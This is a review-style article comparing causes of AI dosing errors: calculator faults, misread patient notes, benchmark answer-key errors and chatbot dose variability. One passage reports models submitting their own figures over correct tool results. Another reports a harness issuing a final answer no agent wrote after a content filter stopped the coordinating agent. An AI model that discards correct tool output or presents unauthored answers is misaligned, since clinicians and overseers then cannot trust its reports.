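The opposite error is to reject a correct result. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) gave a selection of models a calculator and a restricted code interpreter for 1,100 medical calculations. Some models improved greatly, while others hardly changed or got worse. The researchers then sorted the questions on which each model did worse with the tools than without them.

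Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 44 such questions. In 13 of them, a tool returned the correct value but the model submitted a different one. GPT-5.1 did this in about 4 of its 54 and made no tool call in 24, although the test setup may have discarded its reasoning between calls. Most models rarely or never changed a correct tool result. They usually went wrong by not using the tools, or by using them and still calculating the wrong answer.

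*ToolFailBench* covers similar mistakes in 1,000 tasks from medicine, law, finance and other fields. It uses tool results that a model is unlikely to guess, so an answer from memory is easy to spot. The best of 19 models scored 86.33% on its measure of clean tool use. Some Llama 3.1 models called tools even for questions that needed none.

An invented example shows why it is unsafe for an agent to always trust a tool or always distrust it. Suppose a calculator returns a wrong dose once in 1,000 calls, and the agent makes a mistake once in 100 when it calculates the dose itself. Over 10,000 doses, the agent would pass on about 10 wrong doses if it always trusted the calculator, and produce about 100 if it always did its own calculations. Trusting the calculator is better here, but the agent would then pass on all the calculator's errors, including any tenfold overdose.

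Selective distrust can also do harm. If the agent detected faults at the rates Kraishan measured, it would flag about 6 of the 10 wrong results but also about 2,700 correct ones. If it then replaced every flagged result with its own calculation, it would correct about 6 doses and introduce errors into about 27. The rates come from other kinds of task, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but false alarms will outnumber real ones whenever faults are rare. An agent that suspects a result should therefore get an independent check or stop, rather than substitute its own figure. The check needs a low rate of false alarms, because stopping 2,700 times would be unworkable.

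### One bug, many patients

A fault in a shared tool can harm more people at once than independent misreadings are likely to. Suppose an agent doses 100 children, with a 1% chance of misreading each child's weight. On average one child gets a wrong dose, and if the misreadings are independent, the chance that more than five do is below one in a thousand. Now suppose the agent reads every weight correctly, but there is a 1% chance that its calculator has a bug that makes every dose wrong. The average is still one wrong dose, but either all 100 children get one or none do.

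Repeating a run can expose a misreading, because the second answer may differ, but it does not expose a bug in a dose calculator that gives both runs the same wrong result. Two different models that share the calculator would also agree on the wrong dose.

The bug is easier to repair than a misreading, however. An engineer can enter the same inputs, get the same wrong result, correct the formula once and add the case to the calculator's tests. The engineer can then use the log of tool calls to find which earlier patients were affected. Researchers have found such bugs in medical calculator code and in tools that models wrote themselves. A misreading may disappear when someone repeats the task, which makes its cause harder to find. In Kraishan's study, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, even without an injected fault.

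Some tool faults are intermittent, such as a database that times out only when it is busy. An agent's misreadings can also be systematic. If software drops the unit from a column heading whenever it converts a certain form, the agent may misread every patient's weight on that form. Correcting the conversion software once can prevent the error for all later patients.

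## Which causes more wrong results, reading errors or tool faults?

The answer depends largely on who built the tool and how well it was tested. Tool faults seem to be rare in calculators that people built by hand for the task, and most errors there are probably the agent's. When a language model writes the calculators and somebody tests them on a few examples, tool faults and reading errors can be about equally common. Without that testing, tool faults can be several times as common as reading errors.

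Most of the evidence comes from a single medical test set, *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which has 1,047 cases for 55 popular medical calculators. Each case has a patient note averaging about 530 words, a question asking for a particular value, and a reference answer. Some calculators are formulas, such as Cockcroft–Gault, and others are scores that add up points for age, symptoms and earlier illnesses. For most formulas, an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference, but scores and dates must match exactly.

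A model without tools has to recall the formula, find the inputs in the note and do the arithmetic. Khandekar and colleagues classified each wrong answer by the first of these steps to fail. GPT-4, the best model they tested, got 62% of cases wrong when it reasoned step by step without a worked example. Of those errors, 57% were classified as a wrong formula or scoring rule, 30% as a misread input and 13% as an arithmetic mistake. With a worked example for the same calculator, it got 49% of cases wrong, and the shares were 40%, 27% and 33%. Misreadings were a minority both times, but this method undercounts them because an answer with both a wrong formula and a misread weight counts only as a formula error.

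### What a calculator removes

A calculator can apply the formula and do the arithmetic, so an agent that gets either wrong by working without one has made a tool-choice error.

In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT alone answered about a third of their trials wrongly across 48 calculation tasks. In 10,000 further trials, they gave models reference material to search, a program for running code, or a calculator made for each task. The task-specific calculators helped most, cutting wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based ones.

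More than nine in ten of the GPT-based agents' errors therefore disappeared once a calculator supplied the formula and the arithmetic. The remaining 4.8% error rate is an upper limit on their misreadings in these trials, since it also includes any wrong choice of calculator and any fault in the calculators. If the LLaMA-based agents, with their 16% error rate, faced the same tasks with the same calculators, then faulty calculators can explain at most about 5 of those 16 percentage points, and the agents must have caused at least about 11.

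In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) examined which kinds of error remain. They removed 108 faulty cases from MedCalc-Bench and had a language model label every error in each answer, so one answer could have several labels. Their system, MedRaC, looks up the formula and has the model write a short program for the arithmetic. The table shows how many errors Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, made on the remaining 940 cases.

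| Kind of error | No aids | Formula lookup only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 211 | 776 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 318 | 91 | 74 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 107 | 181 | 83 |
| Input left out | 308 | 142 | 430 | 131 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 213 | 416 | 237 |
| Clinical meaning misjudged | 305 | 238 | 318 | 223 |

The two aids together cut arithmetic errors by 83% and formula errors by 78%, but wrong values by only 21%. Wrong values, previously one of the less common errors, became the most common. Unit-conversion errors fell by 59%, mostly because of the formula lookup. A formula that states the unit of each input probably makes the model more likely to convert.

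With code alone, the model took wrong values from the note more often than with no aids. Writing a program may have left this small model less able to attend to the note, or wrong values may be easier to spot in a program. Small differences in the table also mean little, because the labelling model agreed with medical experts on wrong values 75% of the time, about as often as a non-expert did.

### Eighty misreadings and sixty-six tool faults

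Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, separated reading from calculation more cleanly. GPT-5.5 wrote one program for each of the 55 calculators, using rules the system had retrieved from medical websites. The researchers ran each program on eight randomly chosen cases with known answers and returned any failures to GPT-5.5 for up to four rounds of repair. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained further for the job, then read each patient note and filled in a form listing the calculator's inputs and the allowed units. The program calculated the answer from the completed form.

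This design separates reading from calculation, so the completed form shows which step failed. The test used a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench with 1,100 cases, 20 for each calculator. The system answered 954 correctly, including the kidney example of the 87-year-old man weighing 48 kg, for whom it returned 25.24 mL/min. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 had at least one wrong input and 66 had only correct inputs.

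One of the misreadings concerned a 47-year-old man in an emergency department. The HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in people with chest pain, gives one point for one or two risk factors and two points for three or more. The man had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. High cholesterol is his third risk factor in the reference answer, but the note only implied it and the reader marked it absent, so he scored 4 instead of 5. Both scores fall in the middle risk band, so the error would probably not have changed his treatment.

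In one of the tool faults, the question asked for the dose of dexamethasone equivalent to a patient's 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone. Both drugs are steroids, but dexamethasone is much stronger. The program identified drugs by searching for parts of their names, and it searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated the drug as cortisone, which is weaker. It returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.029 mg, about 19% too little. The result looks ordinary, but a single hydrocortisone case among the eight test cases should have exposed the bug, so the tests presumably included none. If one case in ten involves a particular drug, eight random cases will miss that drug 43% of the time.

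The difference between 80 misreadings and 66 tool errors is too small to show that misreadings are more common. If both causes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time. The categories also skew the comparison in opposite directions. Zhong and colleagues counted a case as a misreading when it had both a wrong input and a faulty program, but their "generated-tool errors" include answers that failed only because of rounding, a date boundary or the format of the answer, some of which would harm nobody.

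The researchers also ran the programs on perfect inputs, which measures tool faults without any misreadings. They compared GPT-5.5 with two other models as the author of the programs, and also had GPT-5.5 write programs directly, without looking up the rules or repairing failures. Converted from percentages into cases out of 1,100, the results are:

| Who wrote the programs, and how | Wrong with perfect inputs | Wrong with inputs read from the notes |
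|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no lookup or repair | 281 | 294 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, lookup and repair | 171 | 262 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, lookup and repair | 121 | 189 |
| GPT-5.5, lookup and repair | 56 | 146 |

With perfect inputs, the programs GPT-5.5 wrote directly were right in 74% of cases, compared with 95% after lookup and repair. The directly written programs failed 281 times, about three and a half times the number of misreadings (80).

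Misreadings added 90 wrong answers for the best programs but only 13 for the direct programs. A misread input adds no wrong answer if the program would have been wrong anyway. If misreadings and the direct programs' own errors had overlapped only by chance, misreadings would still have added about 70 wrong answers, so the reader and the direct programs probably failed on many of the same difficult cases.

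The counts also differ slightly. The best programs failed in 56 cases with perfect inputs, yet Zhong and colleagues attribute 66 failures to them. At least ten of these failures apparently occurred only with the reader's inputs, even though those inputs counted as correct. A drug name or date in a slightly different form could cause this. One could reasonably blame either the reader's wording or the program's failure to accept it.

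The reader's performance, like the programs', depended on its set-up. Without the form's field definitions and accompanying examples, the system got 229 cases wrong instead of 146. The 80-to-66 split therefore describes one small reader paired with one set of programs. A larger model would probably misread fewer notes, and tool faults would then make up most of the errors unless the programs also improved.

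### From wrong inputs to wrong answers

The reader in this system got 97.47% of inputs right. That sounds better than it is, because a calculation usually needs several inputs. The 55 calculators have 328 inputs between them, or about six each. If errors were independent, the chance that a case has at least one wrong input would be

1 − 0.9747⁶ ≈ 0.14,

or about 157 of the 1,100 cases. In fact only 80 cases, or 7.3%, had a wrong answer and a wrong input.

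Wrong inputs probably cluster in the same cases, which would explain part of the gap. If the reader confused two hospital visits, for example, it could take several values from the wrong one. With 20 cases for each calculator, the reader filled in 6,560 inputs and got about 166 wrong. If each affected case had two wrong inputs on average, only about 83 cases would be affected, which is close to the actual figure.

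Another reason is that some wrong inputs don't change the answer. If the man with chest pain had also been a smoker, he would have had four risk factors, and missing one would still have left him with the full two points. Small input errors can also be harmless in a formula, because an answer within 5% counts as correct. The published totals don't show how much each reason contributes. The difference matters because an error that is harmless in one score may do harm if the agent reuses the same input in another calculation.

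Variation in the number of inputs explains little of the gap. If half the calculators had two inputs and half had ten, independent errors would still affect 13.8% of cases. The variation matters more for individual calculators. In the original test set, the one with the most inputs has 31, and at the same error rate 55% of its cases would have at least one wrong input.

A developer who compares readers only by their share of correct inputs can therefore choose badly. Zhong and colleagues also tried GLM-4 as the reader, and it got a high share of inputs right without a matching gain in correct answers.

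### Errors in the reference calculators

People also write faulty calculators. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) checked the benchmark's 55 calculators against their clinical sources and corrected more than 20 errors. Nine were wrong formulas or rules, five were programming bugs, and the rest involved thresholds and rounding. The audit's examples cover roughly a third of the calculators.

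Some of these errors were large, including two that produce no error message. To compare opioids, doctors convert them to an equivalent amount of morphine. One calculator multiplied the strength of a fentanyl patch by 0.13, whereas current US guidance uses 2.4. A patch that releases 50 micrograms an hour would then count as 6.5 mg of morphine a day instead of 120 mg. The code for another calculator had "liver_diease" instead of "liver_disease", so the program never found the entry and gave patients with liver disease no points for it.

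Rounding errors are milder. In the hydrocortisone case, the reference answer of 6.029 mg appears to come from shortening a conversion factor of 0.0375 to 0.037. The full factor gives 6.11 mg, which is just over 1% higher.

Krohn-Grimberghe also estimated why models find the test set difficult. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, answered 51.9% of cases correctly with the ordinary prompt and 81.5% when the prompt included the calculator's formula or rules. Recalling the formula therefore accounts for about 30 percentage points of the difficulty. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes another 5 to 13 points to arithmetic and only 3 to 5 to finding the right inputs.

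The estimate for formulas is fairly direct, although GLM-4.6V may sometimes have used a code tool in the ordinary runs. The other two estimates are weaker. They depend on a test in which GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model with access to search and other tools, tried the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong after being given the formula and some extra guidance. GPT-5.2-Thinking solved 140 of them. This improvement is counted as mainly arithmetic, but a stronger model also reads better, so GLM-4.6V had probably misread some of the 140. The figure of 3 to 5 points is therefore closer to the reading error rate of a strong model than to that of a typical one.

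The paper's example shows how a misreading could lead to the wrong drug dose. A 51-year-old man had a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 mg/dL six days later in the emergency department. GLM-4.7 used the earlier value, which gave a clearance of about 61 mL/min instead of the correct value of about 30. He could then be given a full dose of a drug when he needed a reduced one.

Of the 58 cases that GPT-5.2-Thinking also failed, Krohn-Grimberghe judged 29 to be the model's own errors, 10 to be ambiguous, and 19 to be the result of faults in the reference answers or the scoring. As models improve, faults in the reference answers make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

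Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimate that at least 27% of the answers in the benchmark's original key were wrong or belonged to questions that the note could not answer. The benchmark's developers had used GPT-4 to extract values from most of the notes, asked medical professionals to check them, and then run programs to calculate the answers. Both extraction and calculation introduced errors. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, and in another a program counted part of a coma score twice. Physicians recalculated 50 of the most disputed answers without seeing the originals, and their results matched the originals in only 10 cases.

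Errors in the answer key can distort the share of wrong results attributed to each cause, as well as the total. If the key contains a misread value, a model that reads the note correctly appears to have misread it. This affects the early GPT-4 figures most, because Wang, Xia and colleagues removed some faulty cases and Zhong and colleagues used a corrected version. Even after correction, some questions have no single right answer. To convert high doses of methadone to their morphine equivalent, an older US guideline uses a factor of 12 and the current one uses 4.7, so 70 mg a day counts as either 840 or 329 mg of morphine.

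### "Tool errors" in tests where no tool breaks

*Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It reports that "tool errors" make up between 76% and 99% of each agent's errors. For GPT-4o, 76% of errors were tool errors, 15% were wrong input values and 8% were invented input values.

But no tool could break in this test, because the agents received replies that a language model had simulated when the researchers built the test. The researchers scored each agent by comparing its actions with the acceptable sequences of tool calls. Their "tool errors" are therefore the agent's own errors in using tools, such as calling an unsuitable one, and mostly correspond to tool-choice errors. The scoring also raises this category's share of errors, because it ends a sequence at the first action that doesn't match, so an agent that calls the wrong tool can't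 go on to enter a wrong value in the right one.

MedCalc-Bench questions usually name the calculator or the value to compute, so the results above provide little evidence about tool choice. Choosing a calculator is itself hard. In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the right one for a clinical situation from several options. OpenAI's o1, the best of nine models, answered 66.0% of a 100-question subset correctly, compared with an average of 79.5% for two human annotators. In *MedCalc-Pro* (2026), wrong values were the most common error when a case needed one calculator, and wrong selection was the most common when it needed several.

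In tasks other than calculation, the main problem may be neither misreadings nor tool faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions, back to the first error. That error arose in the agents' goals, plans or knowledge in 71 runs, at the interface with tools in 10, and in the outside environment in 2. However, most of the early errors were wrong decisions or made-up facts rather than misreadings. A language model labelled the errors, so the exact counts are uncertain.

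Wang, Wen and colleagues also found that in 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had written. The original labels could not identify the harness as the cause of these failures because they named a responsible agent for every run.

### What would change the answer

The answer depends most on who wrote the tool and how it was tested. Letting GPT-5.5 look up the rules and repair errors cut its programs' failures from 281 to 56, with the same reader. Other calculators written by models are of similar quality. *AgentMD* describes a system that wrote more than 2,000 calculators from medical abstracts, and a sample of 100 passed 91.6% of their tests. A hospital that lets its agent write a new calculator for each task should expect more tool faults than one that uses a small, well-tested set. Tools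 written by people can also have faults, as with the fentanyl factor.

The counting method can also change which cause ranks first. A researcher may count only the earliest error, as Khandekar and colleagues did, or allow several labels for one run, as in *ToolMATH* (2026). *AgentRx* (2026) separately labels invalid calls, misread tool output and unreachable tools, which a broader scheme might combine as "tool errors". If researchers count bugs instead of wrong answers, the hydrocortisone bug counts once however many patients it affects, whereas each misreading usually counts separately.

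A test set that gives every calculator 20 cases also doesn't reflect how often a hospital uses each one. Zhong and colleagues found that the program caused most failures in steroid conversion, while misread inputs caused most failures in the HEART score and similar scores. A ward that converts many steroid doses would therefore see a larger share of tool faults than a chest-pain clinic using the same agent.

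Besides frequency, risk depends on how often staff catch the errors and how severe they are. Suppose staff notice 30% of the 80 misreadings, because the right value is in the patient's note, but only 10% of the 66 tool faults. Then 56 misreadings and about 59 tool faults would get through, and tool faults would become the larger problem. If half of the tool faults were harmless differences in rounding or format, only about 30 harmful ones would get through, and misreadings would again be the larger problem. Severity can matter even more. The fentanyl fault makes a result about eighteen times too small, while the missed risk factor changed a score by one point within the same risk band.

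## How often do language models get medication doses wrong?

The better models make few mistakes when a question gives every number and leaves only the arithmetic, but they do much worse when they have to decide what the dose should be. In a test on patients with failing kidneys, six chatbots' answers matched expert recommendations 63% of the time on average. In a review of real patient records, one model got everything right for fewer than half the patients. These figures can't be combined into a single error rate because the researchers counted different things as errors and chose their cases differently.

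### A medication review on NHS records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, on the health records of adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The model received one patient's record at a time and had to list any problems with the patient's medicines and propose a remedy. It answered in a single pass without tools, so it was not an agent and could not look up a drug or ask a question.

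The researchers picked 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. The first hundred came from the 8,326 patients whose records showed at least one of ten known signs of unsafe prescribing. The second hundred had none of these signs but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their GP. The last hundred also had none of the signs, and the model had flagged a problem in 50 of them. The researchers excluded 23 patients with poor records, leaving 277. This sample has a much higher proportion of at-risk patients than an ordinary practice, so its error rates don't apply to patients in general.

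A clinician with expertise in medication safety then judged the model's output and found that 206 of the 277 patients had a significant problem. The model had flagged all 206 and correctly passed 59 of the other 71. But its list of problems was fully correct for only 121 of the 206 patients, and its remedy was also fully correct for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly passed, the model's answer was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

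The reference standard was one clinician's judgement, and the clinician saw the model's answer before judging it, which probably made agreement more likely. To estimate the effect, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient and found that its flags often changed between runs. They estimated that a new run would agree with the clinician on about 88% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician had seen. The perfect score on the 206 patients is probably too high for the same reason.

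The records could not have served as an answer key, because patients' medicines changed within three months about as often after reviews that recorded a problem (30.8%) as after reviews that recorded none (30.2%).

### Right numbers, wrong conclusions

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence in incomplete information | 51 | Withhold methotrexate because of an interaction, without consulting a specialist |
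| A guideline applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Restart four kinds of heart medicine that a frail woman of 80 had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding of how UK care works | 30 | Stop one of two ramipril prescriptions that together make up the intended dose |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Treat Monomil XL, a heart medicine, as an opioid |
| Right aim, unsafe steps | 23 | Stop amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

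Of the 178 failures, 25 (14%) were wrong facts. Normand and colleagues class the other 153 (86%) as failures to reason about the context.

In the ramipril case, a 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg of this blood-pressure medicine because no single tablet contains the 3.75 mg she needed. The model read both strengths correctly but took the second prescription for a mistake and recommended stopping it, which would have cut her dose by a third. It did this even though its instructions included a warning that doctors often combine prescriptions this way.

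Language models can get doses wrong even when units and tools are not at fault. A model that read every value correctly and had a perfect calculator would still have made the ramipril error. None of the five causes in the table concerns units, and tool faults could not occur because the model had no tools. Correcting all 25 factual failures, for example by looking up each drug's composition and the current guideline, would have left the other 153.

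But the 86% figure does not show how errors divide in general. The task required little arithmetic, whereas the calculator tests specified the calculation and left little to judge. Some of the contextual failures, such as acting on an old entry without checking that it still applied, would also count as reading errors here. The set-up probably encouraged overconfidence too, because the prompt required a specific action and ruled out phrases such as "consider", and the records lacked the free-text notes in which a doctor might have explained why a frail patient had stopped her medicines.

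A clinician also graded how much harm each failure would do if someone followed the advice unchecked. About 48% would do no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One was potentially severe, because the model recommended stopping verapamil immediately without recognising that the drug was controlling the patient's heart rate. None seemed likely to cause a death. Normand and colleagues caution that medication review may offer fewer chances for disastrous errors than emergency prescribing.

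The researchers used an automatic scorer to compare six configurations of four open models, and the one that produced these failures scored highest. The choice of model therefore does not explain the failures, at least among those the researchers could run. Giving the model more time to reason lowered its score slightly. It did worse on complicated patients, with a mean score of 0.83 out of 1 for those on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on fifteen or more.

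### Knowing the rule and applying it

Errors of judgement can be far more dangerous than most errors in the NHS study. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes a way for hospitals to review failures of clinical AI, includes a sample case form about methotrexate. A 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a new doctor to renew her prescription for 10 mg a day, as printed on her pill bottle. Patients with this disease take methotrexate once a week, so a daily dose gives them seven times as much and can kill them. On the form, Claude Opus 4.7 recommends the daily refill with routine monitoring. It copied the drug, amount and frequency correctly, but the source was wrong. A single example cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that reading a record accurately does not prevent a dosing error when the record already contains one.

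*Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) introduces DoseBench, a test on over-the-counter medicines. Even with the dosing rules supplied, models made mistakes when they had to combine several doses over time or when the question left out important information.

Suppose a label allows 1,000 mg of a painkiller every four hours and at most 4,000 mg in 24 hours. Someone who took 1,000 mg at 8 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. asks at midnight whether another dose is safe. A model that checks only the interval would approve the dose because four hours have passed, but it would bring the total to 5,000 mg in 16 hours.

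Giving the models the medicine's official label often improved their accuracy, but it made them worse at recognising that information was missing. A checklist made them more cautious. Models given both wrongly approved fewer doses but missed more of the questions that had no definite answer. A developer who adds a drug reference to an agent should test incomplete requests separately, because the agent may get worse at these even if its average score rises.

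### Six chatbots and three patients with failing kidneys

Working out the right dose is especially difficult when a patient's kidneys are failing or a machine is doing their work. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, asked six chatbots for antibiotic doses for three invented patients:

- a woman of 25 whose kidneys had suddenly failed and who was not on dialysis
- a boy of 11 on continuous dialysis
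- a girl of 2 on an unusually intensive form of it.

Six investigators asked the free version of each chatbot the same questions between July and September 2025, although two of the investigators had an institutional subscription to Copilot.

A formula alone is not enough to estimate the first patient's kidney function. She weighs 60 kg, and her creatinine has doubled in a day to 3.0 mg/dL. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, with its usual 15% reduction for women, gives a clearance of about 27 mL/min. But she has produced no urine for 24 hours, so her kidneys are clearing almost nothing.

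Before asking the chatbots, the investigators agreed on the right doses from the research literature and their own clinical experience. They also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. An answer got full credit if the dose, interval and infusion time all matched, and partial credit if only the total daily dose did. Each investigator put every question to one chatbot three times, in a new browser session each time. The last column shows how far, on average, the highest daily dose exceeded the lowest in these repeats.

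| Chatbot | Match with the investigators' doses | Match with Lexicomp | Spread between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% |

A spread of 469% means that ChatGPT's highest dose was nearly six times its lowest. The largest spread among all the chatbots was 1,000%, with the highest dose eleven times the lowest. A doctor who asks once sees only one of these answers, with no sign that the next would differ. ChatGPT never acknowledged uncertainty about its ability to answer, while Claude did all 18 times, either in its first response or when asked to explain it.

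The two middle columns also differ a good deal, most of all for Claude. Experts do not fully agree on doses for such patients, and Hambrick and colleagues accept that a range is often defensible, so a mismatch is not always a dangerous dose. They did not grade the harm, and they counted a refusal as a mismatch, although refusing is much safer than giving a wrong dose. Even so, they consider an elevenfold spread far beyond what is clinically acceptable.

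In one answer about the girl, who weighed 10 kg, Claude correctly calculated how much fluid the dialysis machine would clear in an hour. It then recommended 320–400 mg of meropenem a day without showing how it got there. The literature supports 800–1,200 mg. Claude also misconverted its dose to 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour instead of 1.3–1.7. A nurse who followed the daily total would give the girl half the right amount or less, while programming the hourly rate into a pump would give her 3,120–4,080 mg a day, several times too much. A hurried reader could easily trust either number because the equations at the start were correct.

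### Nurses and models on the same sums

Models appear to do much better when the prescribed dose is already known. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine dose calculations to 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards and to three models. In one question, a 10 kg child should receive 10 mg of dipyrone, a painkiller, per kilogram of body weight, from a bottle labelled 1.25 g per 5 mL. The child needs 100 mg and each millilitre contains 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 mL. Someone who misread 1.25 g as 125 mg would give 4 mL, ten times too much.

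The nurses got 93% of the answers right on average, and 83% on their hardest question. ChatGPT-4o and a Claude model (the paper gives its version as both 3.0 and 3.5) got all nine questions right. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, got six right, and its three wrong doses were apparently all too low. The researchers did not grade the severity of any of the errors.

Nine questions are too few to establish that a model is safe, because a model that got 28% of such questions wrong would still answer all nine correctly about one time in twenty. The perfect scores are still believable, since current models can do far harder mathematics. But the questions supplied the numbers needed for each calculation, so an agent could score 100% without being able to find a value in a record or recognize that a prescription, such as the daily methotrexate, should not be renewed.

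### OpenEvidence, Doximity and rival claims

OpenEvidence did best in the kidney study, but it can still make dangerous errors. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found that OpenEvidence recommended wrong doses of a heart medicine, including one that was dangerously high. It also answered a question about managing miscarriage with research that did not apply. These examples show how severe its errors can be, but not how often they occur. OpenEvidence's maker claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it, so a recurring error could affect many patients.

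Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company unveiled new models on 8 September 2026, the same day the university published its account, and that its Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Bergsbaken's team must have tested an earlier version, so newer ones may avoid the errors the team found. But the exam score is weak evidence of that, because MedQA questions are multiple-choice and a doctor asking for a dose doesn't supply a list of options that includes the correct answer.

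In October 2026 Doximity, a US company that runs a professional network for doctors, published its own comparison. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports the company's conclusion that general-purpose models make many dosing errors and that its new dose-verification tool outperformed them. Doximity has a commercial interest in this result. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) reports that more than 190 health systems had bought the company's AI suite by November, and describes the launch of its product DoseCheck as part of an effort to compete on clinical reliability.

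The result is still plausible, because a product that looks up doses in a checked database should beat a model that answers from memory. Doximity's own assistant partly works this way. About 30% of the questions it receives concern drugs, and Doximity now answers many of them with peer-reviewed text, none of it written by AI.

The size of the advantage is harder to trust, because it depends on which questions the company chose, where the reference answers came from, and whether the general models could search for information. If the answers came from the product's own database, for example, the product would match them even where the database was wrong.

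Other comparisons rank the products differently. Doximity's assistant came first in the NOHARM study, which Wu and colleagues ran on requests for specialist advice. OpenEvidence's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that its score was unreliable because a rigorous study would not allow "re-tests". Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared general models with medical products on 100 questions from physicians, some of them about medicines. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Those questions were not specifically about doses, so the result doesn't contradict Doximity's, but it is a reason not to assume that a medical product is safer than a general one.

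A test that scores only the stated dose would also miss omissions, which made up most of the harmful errors in the NOHARM study. For example, a model would pass if it gave the right dose but left out that the patient needs a blood test first.

### How often people get it wrong

StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, ranks medication errors as the most common preventable cause of harm to patients. Levin and colleagues cite a 2022 review that puts the rate of medication errors at 31% in children and 13% in adults. Doses for children are more error-prone because staff usually have to calculate them from the child's weight.

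Most medication errors do no lasting damage, so harm is less common than error. Normand and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of patients suffer preventable harm from medicines, and that more than a quarter of these events are severe or life-threatening. If each affected patient had one such event, at least one patient in 80 would suffer severe preventable harm. Estimates of deaths are much less certain, ranging from 1,700 to 22,000 a year in the UK.

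None of these figures separates tenfold overdoses from smaller mistakes, although a few tenfold errors can do more harm than many small ones. A children's hospital that wants to compare an agent with its staff would need to count its staff's tenfold errors, including those a pharmacist or nurse caught in time.

The human percentages also cannot be compared directly with the models' results. The chatbots in the kidney study failed to match the investigators' doses about 37% of the time, but the investigators chose three unusually difficult patients, whereas the 13% error rate in adults comes from ordinary care. A specialist who answered the same three questions unaided might also have disagreed with the investigators fairly often.

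### Which comparison is fair?

The fair comparison depends on the job the model would do. If it would take over a nurse's arithmetic, its answers should be compared with those of nurses working alone on the same questions, as in Levin's study. Even then, nurses answering a survey don't have the second check that a colleague may provide on the ward.

A fair test of a model that advises doctors compares doctors who have its advice with doctors who don't. Normand and colleagues describe such a trial by Korom and colleagues, covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with a GPT-4o-based assistant made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it. The researchers detected no harm caused by the advice, but patients' short-term outcomes did not differ significantly. These results concern treatment in general, so a study of pharmacists working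 with a model would test dosing more directly.

An agent that would act alone should be compared with the whole existing process, including the prescriber, the pharmacist, the nurse and the warnings in the ordering software. The NHS study doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody asked a GP or pharmacist to review the same 277 records unaided. The 206 patients with a significant problem were already under ordinary care, which had left the problem in place. The figure of 46.9% therefore doesn't show that the model was worse than a busy GP practice.

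### Answering a question and placing an order

A chatbot's wrong dose harms a patient only if somebody acts on it. An agent that places orders acts on its own answer unless its designers require a person to approve it. The agent also has to select the patient, product, strength, route and frequency in the hospital's software, and it can get any of these wrong even when the dose is right.

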